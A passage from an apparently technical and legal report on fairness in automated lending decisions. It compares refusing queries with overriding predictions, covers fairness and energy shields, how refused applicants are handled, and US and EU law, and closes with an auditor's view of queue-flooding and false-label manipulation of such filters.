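where θ is a number between 0.5 and 1. In this region, everyone from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone from the favoured group gets the unfavourable one. Outside it, the model's decision stands.

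For the lender whose scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, a θ of 0.6 gives a critical region from 0.4 to 0.6. The lender then has an effective cutoff of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, which closes the 25-point gap. Schreuder and Chzhen's parity rule without refusals has the same cutoffs, so errors rise by the same amount, from 28.8% to 30.0%. The rise is small even though the lender overrides 12.5% of the decisions in each group, because the model was almost as likely to be wrong as right about these people.

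The operator tries different values of θ on a validation sample until the gap is small enough, because the method has no margin to set. The rule doesn't adjust if the applicants later change.

Kamiran and colleagues compared their methods with earlier ones at a remaining gap of 5 points. On data about crime in US communities, their best accuracy was 77%, against 67% for the earlier methods. The advantage was much smaller on the Dutch census of 2001 (79.2% against 78.1%) and on Adult (84.8% against 84.5%).

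These figures count a prediction as correct if it matches records that may themselves be discriminatory. In a more informative test, a model was trained on the 1971 Dutch census and tested on the 2001 census, where the gap between men and women was much smaller. Accuracy rose at first as θ increased from 0.5, and began to fall only when the gap in the predictions had narrowed to about 20 points. Some of the overrides therefore corrected mistakes the model had learned from the older, more unequal data.

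A variant of the method overrides an uncertain decision only if similar people in the other group mostly got a different result. It performed about as well, and the operator can justify each override by pointing to actual cases.

Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, also use uncertainty to pick out predictions that may be biased. Instead of assigning new answers by group, they correct these predictions with LEACE, a technique that removes information about the sensitive attribute from the model's internal representation of a text. The method discards no predictions, and a corrected prediction can stay the same. In tests, it brought post-processing closer to the performance of methods that act on the data or during training. It doesn't set a limit on disparity, so it can't replace a filter where a regulator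 requires such a limit.

### Fairness shields

The fairness shields of Cano and colleagues enforce a limit on the gap between groups. For each query, the shield receives the person's group, the model's decision and the cost of changing that decision, then issues the final decision. The operator sets the limit γ and a horizon T, such as 100 decisions. The gap must be at most γ after decision T in every possible sequence of applicants, but it can be wider before then.

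Many patterns of overrides would meet the limit, and the shield uses the one with the lowest expected cost. To find it, the algorithm works backwards from the horizon. Let v be the expected cost of the overrides still to come. At the horizon, v is zero if the gap is within γ and infinite if it isn't. At every earlier point,

v = sum over possible next queries of P(query) × min(v if the decision stands, v if the shield overrides it + c)

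where c is the cost of that override. Because a missed limit has infinite cost, the shield never makes a choice that could lead to one.

Suppose T is 100, γ is 0.10, every override costs 1, and one decision remains. The lender has approved 30 of 50 applicants in group A and 24 of 49 in group B, a gap of 11 points. If the model approves someone in group A or denies someone in group B, the gap widens, so the shield has to override the decision. The other two decisions bring the gap to 10 points or less, so the shield lets them stand. If all four are equally likely, v is 0.5. The algorithm calculates v for every possible state after 99 decisions, uses those values to calculate v after 98, and continues back to the start.

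Doing this for every possible history would be infeasible, because each step has eight combinations of group, model decision and final decision, which gives about 10⁹⁰ histories of 100 steps. But the shield, like the filter, needs only four counts, which leaves about 4.6 million cases. In general, the work grows as a fixed power of T instead of exponentially. Cano and colleagues computed a shield for demographic parity in about one second.

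The algorithm needs the probability of each kind of query. If the operator's estimates are wrong, the shield overrides more decisions than necessary, but it still meets the limit.

A guarantee that covers every order of arrival can require strange overrides. Suppose the first 20 of 100 applicants all come from group A, and the lender approves 10 and denies 10. The next 79 could also come from group A and the last one from group B. Group B's approval rate would then be either 0% or 100%, and group A's rate could no longer get within 10 points of either. The shield has to prevent this, so it overrides at least one of the first 20 decisions even if the model treats both groups identically.

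If groups A and B are the same size, the chance that the first 20 applicants all come from group A is about one in a million. If group B makes up only 2.6% of applicants, the chance is 59%.

### What the shields cost in accuracy

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on the Adult, German Credit, COMPAS (criminal-risk data from Broward County) and Bank Marketing datasets, using five training methods and limits from 5 to 20 points. Without a shield, 44% of runs ended above the limit for demographic parity and 65% above the limit for equal opportunity. With a shield, every run ended within the limit.

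For demographic parity with a 10-point limit, accuracy fell by less than 2% on Adult by gender, COMPAS by race and German Credit by gender. On Bank Marketing by age, it fell by between 6.5% and 8.7%. The smaller age group makes up only 2.6% of that data, so the need to prepare for lopsided sequences may explain the larger loss.

Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more. On German Credit by gender, with the same limit, the shields removed more than half of the models' accuracy and left them less accurate than a coin toss. Denying almost everyone would have a similar effect, since 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, but the published results don't show whether the shields did this. A looser limit reduces the loss. *Towards Responsible AI*, which bases the penalty for an override on the model's confidence, reports a loss for an ordinary model on the same task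 of 38% at a limit of 15 points and 25% at 20. These tests also reveal the true outcome after each decision, whereas a lender can't learn whether the people it denies would have repaid.

### Shields for repeated periods

A lender that operates for years needs the gap to be within the limit at the end of every period, counting all decisions since launch. Cano and colleagues offer three ways to do this, including the separate periods and the fixed band described earlier. Each has a condition on who applies:

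- Reusing the same shield in every period works if each group sends the same number of people each time.
- Keeping each group's approval rate within a fixed band works if enough people from both groups apply in each period. A band 10 points wide needs at least 10 from each.
- Recalculating the shield at the start of each period, using all past decisions, works if 1/n(A) + 1/n(B) is at most γ plus the current gap, where n is the number of people from a group by the end of the period. With a limit of 10 points and no current gap, 20 people from each group are enough.

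They ran each version for 10 periods of 50 decisions:

| Version | Demographic parity: condition held | Demographic parity: limit met | Equal opportunity: condition held | Equal opportunity: limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield reused | 0% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed band | 44% | 83% | 4% | 56% |
| Recalculated | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The fixed band has the more robust theory but did worst in practice. *Towards Responsible AI* explains that this happens because the fixed-band and recalculated shields stop intervening until the next period once the condition can no longer hold. An operator who chose the fixed band for its guarantee would therefore often have no protection.

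Recalculating the shield also preserved the most accuracy under demographic parity. On Adult by gender, with a 10-point limit, it reduced accuracy by 1.4%, compared with 3.4% for the reused shield and 11.9% for the band. Recalculating takes more computing, which matters for online advertising but matters little for a bank.

### Energy shields

The random overrides mentioned earlier come from *Energy Shields for Fairness*, whose shield keeps pushing the gap towards a target instead of leaving it just inside the limit. The shield keeps every decision that would move the gap towards a chosen point, called the pivot, and overrides the others with a probability that depends on the current gap. This probability, called the "energy", is zero at the pivot and rises on both sides of it.

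Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The lender sets the pivot at zero and uses the function

override probability = 1 − e^(−8.7x²)

where x is the current gap. The shield then overrides 2% of the decisions that would widen a 5-point gap, 8% at 10 points, 29% at 20 points and 54% at 30.

In the long run, the gap settles where the shield's corrections balance the model's own tendency. If the model's gap is G, and G is larger than the target μ, the gap converges to μ exactly when the override probability at that gap is

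(G − μ) / (1 + G)

For the lender, a target of 10 points requires a probability of 0.10/1.20, or 8.3%, which matches the function's output. The shield turns one in twelve of group A's approvals into denials and one in twelve of group B's denials into approvals, so the approval rates become 55% for group A and 45% for group B.

A gap that converges to 10 points can still be above 10 at any given moment, so the operator sets a wide range for the gap at each moment and a narrower one for the long run. The probability that the gap is outside the wide range falls exponentially with the number of decisions, but the proven bound is loose. With equal groups, a target of 10 points and a range of ±25 points, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of being inside the range at a given moment only after about 8,500 decisions. The proof also assumes the model's own gap is already inside the wide range, so a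 lender whose model has a 20-point gap couldn't use the proof to guarantee a 15-point limit. To choose the shield's settings, the paper calculates the early probabilities exactly and uses the bound only for the distant future.

If the model changes unpredictably, the guarantee gets weaker. The proof for this case covers a single rate, such as the share of advertising space that goes to one of two companies. With one of the functions used in the experiments, a shield meant to hold that share at 50% guarantees only that it ends up between 25% and 75%.

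The tests on 500 decisions covered 18 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and training method, with a short-term range of ±15 points and a long-run range of ±7.5. The reused shield of Cano and colleagues made almost as many overrides as the energy shield (23.5 against about 25 per run) but ended with a wider average gap, 3.6 points compared with 2.6. With the energy shield, the gap ended outside the long-run range in one combination, an ordinary model on German Credit with gender as the sensitive attribute. The shield overrode fewer than one decision per run on average there, and the gap ended at 9.5 points. This doesn't contradict the theory, which doesn't guarantee any particular gap after 500 decisions.

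### How many people each method affects

Overriding affects fewer people than refusing. The comparison below was calculated for this text and, like the earlier formula for refusals, assumes two equal groups, approval rates equally far from 50%, and a model whose gap G is larger than the margin γ.

An override in group A turns an approval into a denial. If overrides change a share x of all group A's decisions in this way, and a share y of group B's in the other direction, the gap becomes G − x − y. Meeting the margin therefore requires x + y = G − γ. Since each group makes up half of the applicants,

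share overridden = (G − γ) / 2

The running-count filter refuses (G − γ)/(1 − γ), so the ratio between the two is

share refused / share overridden = 2 / (1 − γ)

For approval rates of 60% and 40%:

| Margin | Overridden | Refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 15.8% | 2.1 |
| Close to 0 | 10% | 20% | 2 |

An override does more because it removes a decision that widens the gap and adds one that narrows it. A refusal only removes one.

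The formula for overrides holds for any approval rates as long as the groups are the same size. The refusal rate varies much more. In the earlier example with approval rates of 30% and 10%, it could be from 6% to 25%, while an operator always has to override 5%. The running-count filter tends towards 6% in that example, so its disadvantage can be small.

The methods also differ in how many loans the lender makes. With 900 applicants in each group and a 10-point margin, the results are:

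| | Model alone | Refusal | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 540 | 440 | 495 |
| Group B approved | 360 | 360 | 405 |
| No decision | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Decision reversed | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Both groups get more approvals with overrides than with refusals. Even in group A, only 45 people lose an approval, compared with 100 under the filter. The lender could also override only denials, approving 90 people in group B whom the model would deny. This would still change 5% of all decisions and nobody would lose an approval, but the lender would have to fund 90 more loans.

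### The harm of a wrong answer and of no answer

The strongest argument for refusal is that an override issues a decision the model predicts to be wrong. Suppose the model is 90% accurate and the lender chooses its overrides without regard to confidence, in the example with a 5% override rate. Per 100 queries:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 10 | 0 |
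| Override | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Refusal | 80 | 9 | 11 |

Overriding produces more correct decisions than refusal, but also five more wrong ones. If someone else decides the refused cases and is right more than 54% of the time, refusal leads to more correct decisions than overriding.

Choosing uncertain cases changes this result. If the model is right about only 55% of the people whose decisions the lender overrides, the number of correct decisions falls just from 90 to 89.5. The person who handles refusals from the same filter would then have to be right about 86% of the time to match it. A lender that uses overrides should therefore set their cost by the model's confidence, as *Towards Responsible AI* does, and not treat every override as equally costly. (A filter could also favour uncertain cases, but one based only on running counts doesn't.)

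The totals count all mistakes equally, but mistakes affect people differently. A group A applicant who would have repaid loses a loan because of an override and may never find out why. The lender can't honestly attribute the denial to that person's finances. A group B applicant who gets a loan and then defaults can be worse off than if the lender had denied it. Kamiran and colleagues use the term "reverse discrimination" for favouring members of a disadvantaged group without a legitimate explanation, and they criticise earlier methods for allowing it. An applicant whose query is refused at least knows that the system gave no decision, and can look for one elsewhere.

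Refusing queries and overriding decisions both make the outcome depend on a person's group, which raises legal questions. These are more serious for overrides, because two applicants who differ only in group can get opposite answers, whereas with refusals one gets an answer and the other gets none.

### When each is easier to defend

Overrides make the most sense when there is good evidence that the model's uncertain decisions are biased against a group, because an override may then correct a mistake, as some did in the Dutch census test. They are also reasonable when an answer is needed immediately and a wrong one does little harm. In the advertising example from *Energy Shields for Fairness*, an override changes which company's ad a visitor sees. If no one is available to decide refused cases, a refusal may amount to a denial, and overriding affects fewer people than refusing does.

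When the answer is a matter of fact, refusing to give it is easier to defend than changing it. If a model correctly finds a disease on a chest X-ray, reporting that the patient is healthy in order to balance the groups would be indefensible. Withholding the result and asking a doctor to look is at least safe, if the doctor does so promptly. Likewise, few people would accept keeping a defendant in jail because the court had already released too many members of the same group.

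Refusal also works with any number of outcomes, because the filter doesn't have to choose a replacement. The shields described here handle two groups and two outcomes. With ten possible digits, an operator overriding a "7" would have to decide which wrong digit to report.

The problem with overrides remains under human review if the reviewer sees only the changed answer. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests using a shield to adjust a model's recommendations before an expert sees them. The expert would then weigh a recommendation the model never made, and might trust it because it appears to come from the model. An operator with experts available could show them the original prediction, the model's confidence in it and the reason the shield would change it, and let them decide.

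## Deciding what happens to a refused person

A refused person still needs a decision, and the operator has to choose how they get one. This choice largely determines whether the gap between groups narrows in practice, and may determine whether the filter is lawful.

The lender from the earlier example has 900 applicants a month from each group. Its model approves 540 in group A and 360 in group B, and with a 10-point margin the filter refuses 100 people in each group, all approvals in group A and all denials in group B. The lender can handle these 200 people in four ways:

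| Fallback | Wait for the applicant | Cost to the lender | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Hours or days | Staff time | The reviewers' own |
| Second model | Seconds, or longer if it needs more documents | Building and maintaining another model | Often the same as the first model's |
| Later retry | Unpredictable | Almost nothing | The first model's |
| No service | None, but they must apply elsewhere | Lost business | Every good applicant refused |

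If a review takes 45 minutes, reviewing the 200 refused cases takes 150 hours a month, about one full-time job. At $40 an hour, each review costs $30.

A second model trained on the same records will probably make most of the same decisions. If the lender has one with a much smaller gap and similar accuracy, it should use that model for everyone. A second model makes more sense if it uses information too expensive to collect from every applicant, such as a year of bank statements. But refused applicants then have to supply documents that others don't.

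Retrying works when the gap is temporary. If the model's long-run gap is 8 points and chance has pushed it to 10, the filter will soon be able to release the refused decisions. In the lender's case, the model's long-run gap is 20 points, so the filter can release only 440 group A approvals a month while the model produces 540. The queue grows by 100 people a month in each group. If the lender handles applications in order of arrival, after about four and a half months a new group A applicant whom the model approves will wait more than a month.

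Offering refused people no service costs the lender little but denies loans to applicants who would have repaid them. Suppose the model's predictions are correct for 90% of the refused people. Then 90 of those in group A and 10 of those in group B would have repaid a loan, and none of them gets one. Without the filter, only the 10 in group B would have been denied loans.

### When the fallback agrees with the model

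If the fallback makes the same decisions as the model, the filter has no effect on who gets a loan. The 100 refused applicants in group A are approved, which brings the group back to 540 out of 900, or 60%. The 100 in group B are denied, which leaves that group at 360 out of 900, or 40%. The gap among applicants who were not refused is still 10 points, but the gap in final outcomes is 20.

When coverage is the same in both groups, the final gap is a weighted average:

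final gap = c × (gap among answered people) + (1 − c) × (gap among refused people)

where c is the coverage. Here c is 8/9. The refused people have a gap of 100 points, because the fallback approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so the final gap is 8.9 + 11.1 = 20 points. To keep the final gap within the margin, the fallback has to approve refused people from the two groups at rates no more than 10 points apart.

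An accurate reviewer usually won't do that. These are the results if the model is right about 90% of the refused people in each group:

| Who decides the refused cases | Approved in A | Approved in B | Final rates (A and B) | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 48.9% and 40% | 8.9 points |
| A fallback that agrees with the model | 100 | 0 | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
| A reviewer who is always right | 90 | 10 | 58.9% and 41.1% | 17.8 points |
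| A reviewer who is right 85% of the time | 78 | 22 | 57.6% and 42.4% | 15.1 points |
| A coin toss | 50 | 50 | 54.4% and 45.6% | 8.9 points |

The coin toss meets the 10-point margin and the perfect reviewer misses it by a lot, so a small final gap is poor evidence that the reviewers are doing a good job. A perfect reviewer would meet the margin only if the model were right about at most 55% of the refused people, which is barely better than guessing.

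This favours a refusal rule fixed in advance, because it can select the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. In the earlier example of Schreuder and Chzhen's parity rule, the refused applicants had average repayment probabilities of 60% in group A and 40% in group B. A perfect reviewer would approve them at those rates, making the final approval rates 52% and 48%, a gap of 4 points compared with 25 for the model alone. A filter based only on running counts also refuses people whose predictions are high-confidence and probably right, and reviewing them mostly restores the model's decisions.

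### Whether the fallback's decisions should count

In Yaghini and colleagues' algorithm, a refusal leaves the counts unchanged, so the margin doesn't cover later fallback decisions. A lender could make the margin apply to everyone by adding those decisions to the counts.

This can greatly increase the reviewers' work. If they agree with the model, the total gap stays at 20 points and never falls below the margin. The filter then refuses all 540 of group A's approvals and all 540 of group B's denials, because each would widen the gap. Reviewers would have to decide 60% of all applications. At 45 minutes each, that would take 810 hours a month instead of 150.

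It seems more workable to leave the reviewers' decisions out of the filter's table but publish the final gap next to the gap among answered queries. If the final gap stays wide, the lender has to change the model or the way its reviewers decide, because more refusals won't help.

### Choosing cases with the reviewer in mind

Research on handing cases from models to people mostly addresses which cases a person would decide better, rather than what happens to a refused person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a case to an outside decision-maker by taking that person's likely decisions into account.

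Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about applicant A and an 85% chance with applicant B, while a reviewer would have a 60% chance with A and a 95% chance with B. A confidence threshold sends A to the reviewer because the model is less sure about A, which lowers the chance of a correct decision by 10 percentage points. A model that has learned to defer sends B instead and raises the chance of a correct decision by 10 points.

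If reviewers often wrongly deny people in group B, the model can decide more of that group's cases itself and defer others to the reviewers. In experiments by Madras and colleagues, deferring made the whole system more accurate and less biased. It greatly improved accuracy, fairness or both even when the outside decision-makers were inconsistent or biased.

These results don't transfer directly to a refusal filter, whose refusals don't depend on who will decide the case. If the reviewers are harsher on group B than the model is, the filter still sends them the group B applicants the model would deny and lets the group's approvals stand. This happens to limit the harm, since the model would have denied those applicants anyway. But in group A, the filter sends reviewers only applicants the model would approve, so every mistaken denial deprives someone of a loan they would otherwise have received.

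*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a review of this research, warns that deferral systems designed without considering fairness can make existing biases worse, and notes that several later methods left fairness out. It bases the warning on work by Jones and colleagues on confidence thresholds, which measured errors only on the cases the models decided themselves. That work doesn't show how people decide the rest, or whether their mistakes differ by group.

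An operator therefore has to test its own reviewers. Suppose they misjudge 15% of group A and 25% of group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lender needs about 250 cases from each group with known outcomes. At 100 refusals per group per month, collecting those cases takes two and a half months, plus the time it takes for loans to be repaid or default. The lender will never learn whether the people its reviewers denied would have repaid. It can partly compensate for this by giving some files to two reviewers, or by changing the details that suggest an applicant's group and checking whether the decision changes.

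### What reviewers can work out

A refusal can influence the reviewer even if the lender hides the model's prediction. With two groups and two outcomes, a reviewer who knows an applicant's group and how the filter works can infer the prediction and may follow it.

Hiding the group would prevent this, but a name or address may reveal it. The lender could instead mix in other cases. To remove the clue completely, it would have to add 100 people from group A whom the model denied and 100 from group B whom it approved, which would double the reviewers' work. The lender could keep the model's decisions on these extra people and use the reviewers' answers to measure how often they disagree with the model on ordinary cases.

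### The duty to answer in US credit

How the law applies to a refusal filter is unsettled. The arguments below are inferences from the rules and from disputes over related practices, not from rulings on such a filter.

In the United States, lenders are subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and to Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant that it has approved the application, made a counteroffer or taken "adverse action". An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. That is usually the case by the time the model has scored someone, so the 30 days keep running even if the model refuses.

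Regulation B's definition of adverse action, in § 1002.2(c), includes refusing to grant credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer. The definition doesn't depend on whether a model produced a denial, so a lender that never lends to a refused applicant has, in substance, refused credit, even if it records the case as "no decision". The lender therefore probably can't lawfully leave the applicant without a response. It can argue that the application is still pending, but only for 30 days.

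The regulation leaves few other ways to keep a case open:

- **Calling the application incomplete.** A lender can send a notice of incompleteness only if it needs more information from the applicant. If it already has enough to decide, it can't give incompleteness as the reason for a denial.
- **Asking the applicant to withdraw.** The notice duty ends if the applicant expressly withdraws, though the lender must still keep the records. A lender that encouraged withdrawals mainly from people its filter had refused would be treating them differently because of their group.
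- **Passing the application to another lender.** If a third party such as a broker has applied to several lenders and the applicant accepts one lender's offer, the others need not send a notice. If nobody makes an offer, or the applicant accepts none, each lender that took adverse action must comply.

A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can notify applicants orally instead of in writing. When the applicant is a business with revenue above $1 million, the lender has a "reasonable time" to reply and must give written reasons only if asked.

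### The reasons a lender would have to give

After taking adverse action, the lender must send a written notice that either states specific reasons or tells the applicant that they have the right to request them. The reasons must be the principal ones and accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant's score was too low.

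Explaining a refusal is awkward for a lender that offers no service afterward. If the model would have approved an applicant in group A, the lender has no problem with income or credit history to report. The accurate reason is that another approval in the applicant's group would have widened the gap between groups. Citing "our fairness policy" would be too vague, but to be precise, the lender would have to state that it withheld credit partly because of the applicant's race or sex.

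Human review gives the lender reasons to report, but the rules for reporting them don't exactly fit the filter. The CFPB's official commentary covers lenders that combine credit scoring with human judgment. If a person denies the loan after the applicant passes the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the person's assessment. If the score instead fell in a "gray band" that leads to neither approval nor denial, the reasons must come from both stages.

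A refused applicant in group A could be classed as having passed, because the score was high enough for approval, or as falling in a gray band, because the system didn't approve the application. In the gray-band case, the lender may have to explain what the automated stage contributed, and a truthful explanation would mention the filter.

### The ban on treating applicants differently

Regulation B protects applicants from discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, including the application itself, according to the CFPB's overview page, *12 CFR Part 1002*. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (a neutral rule that disadvantages a group). Giannopoulos and colleagues explain that one way to establish disparate treatment in employment law is to ask whether the decision would have been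 different if only the person's protected characteristic had changed.

A refusal filter seems to fail this test because it uses race or sex to decide whom to refuse, even though the model never used either as an input. When group A is ahead in approvals, the filter withholds an approval from someone in group A that it would release for an identical applicant in group B.

The lender's best reply is that a refusal only sends the person to a reviewer, and that careful review is not worse treatment. This would be more convincing if review were quick and left nobody worse off. In the example with reviewers who are right 85% of the time, 22 of the 100 refused applicants in group A lose a loan the model would have approved, while everyone the model approves in group B gets a loan without review. The filter also gives a second chance to 100 people the model denies in group B, but to nobody it denies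 in group A.

Each applicant can still complain about their own treatment if the lender also argues that it isn't hostile to either group and that the filter refuses equal numbers from both. Equal totals don't change the reason for that treatment.

The group label is also hard to obtain. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as the monitoring data they collect for home loans. A filter for car loans or credit cards might have no lawful way to get labels except to predict them, with the errors described earlier.

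### Federal and state changes in 2026

Until recently, a lender could say it needed to narrow the gap to avoid disparate-impact liability. But the CFPB now holds that ECOA, the federal credit discrimination law, doesn't recognise such liability. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026 and removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. The bureau's summary lists no changes to the notice rules.

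The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, and for-profit lenders face extra requirements. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that it practically eliminates for-profit programs. A refusal filter was already hard to defend as a special purpose credit program, because it withholds decisions and approves nobody, and the rule makes that defence even less likely to succeed.

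The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's view, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule.

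A victory for the plaintiffs would restore a legal reason to narrow the gap, but it wouldn't make the filter lawful, because the ban on disparate treatment applies whichever side wins.

Lenders also have to consider state law. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending.

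The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's central argument that the state discarded limits the Supreme Court set on disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The association adds that this makes race-conscious choices the surest way for a lender to avoid liability, although ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid them. No judge had ruled when the article appeared. A lender with a refusal filter could face the same conflict, because the filter might help it meet a state's limit on disparity but would do so by using race at the moment of decision.

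To reduce a gap between groups, a lender can instead measure outcomes by group on past decisions, then retrain the model or drop an input that widens the gap without predicting repayment. These changes may also raise legal questions, but the lender would treat two applicants who differ only in group the same way when they apply.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

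Whether a refusal counts as a "decision" is debatable. The operator can argue that the system decided nothing and only passed the case on. But the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers, and a person who never gets an answer is in much the same position as one who was denied.

In most cases, the fallback probably determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the system automatically denies service, passes the query to a second model or retries it, no human takes part and Article 22 should apply. If a reviewer with real authority decides, the final decision isn't solely automated. A reviewer who simply confirms the model's output may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated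 decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

A filter that uses race faces a separate restriction, because the GDPR treats data on racial or ethnic origin as a special category, along with data on health and religion. Article 22 bars automated decisions based on special categories unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, and both exceptions require suitable safeguards. A filter that withholds an approval because of an applicant's race arguably makes such a decision. Sex isn't a special category, so a filter that compares men and women avoids this restriction.

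### Sensitive data under the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, adds Article 4a to the AI Act. The article allows providers, which develop AI systems, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to providers of other systems and to deployers, which are organisations such as banks that use a system in their work. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

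The operator must meet several conditions, some of which directly affect the filter:

- **Other data must be inadequate.** The operator has to show that it couldn't correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and record why.
- **No other party may receive the data.** A bank couldn't send applicants' race to an outside firm that reviews refused cases.
- **The operator must delete the data** once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

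Article 4a arguably applies to a refusal filter because it covers correcting bias as well as detecting it. The recitals also describe bias correction as a substantial public interest, which is the ground the GDPR requires. The filter can limit its use of personal data by reading the person's group, updating the counts and immediately deleting the label. But an operator that deletes every label can't later check refusals or reviewers' errors by group.

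The case against is that reading every applicant's race indefinitely is hard to call "exceptional" or "strictly necessary", because a constraint in training needs labels only for the training data and an audit needs only a sample. A refusal filter also never finishes correcting the bias, because it leaves the underlying model unchanged. This second argument seems stronger against a permanent filter than against one that a bank uses for a few months while it repairs the model.

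Article 4a's permission to use the data doesn't extend to unequal treatment. EU equality law bans direct discrimination, which Giannopoulos and colleagues define as treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. One directive covers race, and another covers sex in access to goods and services. A neutral practice that disadvantages a group can be justified if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A filter that reads the attribute isn't neutral, so its operator may not be able to use that defence. The race directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages, but a private lender could rely on this only if national law extended such measures to its filter.

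### Explaining a refusal in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using the output of certain high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

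If a reviewer denies someone after a refusal, an explanation that covers only the reviewer's reasons leaves out how the case reached the reviewer. A fuller explanation would add that the model produced an answer and the filter withheld it because of the gap between groups. It might also have to disclose the answer. An applicant in group A who learned that the model would have approved the loan would have a good starting point for a discrimination claim.

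The 2026 amendments leave Article 86 unchanged but postpone the sections that classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. For credit and the other uses listed in Annex III, these sections apply from December 2, 2027, so it is unclear how far a borrower can rely on Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Adding a refusal filter to an old model might count as such a change.

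The GDPR may change too, because a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend it. As of July 1, 2026, the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). An operator planning a filter in the EU should check whether Article 22 has changed before choosing a fallback without human review.

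## Checking the filter for manipulation and misuse

An auditor has to check for misuse by both outsiders and the operator. Outsiders can send queries that shift the filter's counts, and the operator can use refusals to turn people away or to make the disparity between groups look smaller than it is.

### Using up the margin from outside

Every answer changes how much room is left under the margin, so anyone who can submit applications can affect later applicants. The figures for this attack, false labels and the defences were calculated for this text, not taken from published results.

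Suppose a lender has given 1,000 answers in each group, with approval rates of 50% in group A and 45% in group B, and the bound γ is 0.10. An attacker submits fake group A applications that the model is sure to approve. After 111 of them, group A has 611 approvals out of 1,111 and the gap is just under 10 points. The filter then refuses any group A application the model would approve, fake or real, until other decisions narrow the gap enough.

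A single burst does limited damage in this example. The gap among real applicants is still only 5 points, so their answers gradually pull the total away from the margin, and the filter refuses about ten of them on average before there is slack again. To do lasting harm, the attacker has to keep sending fake queries. If 50 fake approvals arrive for every 100 real applicants in each group, the filter will at first refuse about a quarter of group A's real approvals and a quarter of group B's real denials. A lender whose model has a gap wider than γ is more exposed because it has no slack to begin with, so each fake approval that gets through displaces roughly one real decision.

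The attack also costs the lender money. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker can keep triggering a system's expensive fallback until it overloads. In the sustained attack above, the filter refuses about 37 queries, 12 of them fake, for every 200 real applicants. At $30 each, reviewing those 37 queries costs about $1,100.

### False group labels

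Applicants can also lie about their group. When group A has the higher approval rate, a group A member with a strong application has a reason to claim to be in group B, because the filter will then release the approval. The lie also raises group B's recorded approval rate, which lets the filter release more approvals to group A.

The earlier lender has 900 applicants in each group, and its model approves 540 in group A and 360 in group B. If 91 of the approved group A applicants claim to be in group B, the recorded approval rates are 55.5% and 45.5%. The recorded gap is just under 10 points, so the filter has almost nothing to refuse, while the true gap is still 20. These false claims make only 5% of the labels wrong, whereas in the earlier example of random errors, 10% wrong labels reduced a 20-point gap only to 16.

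### Defences and their costs

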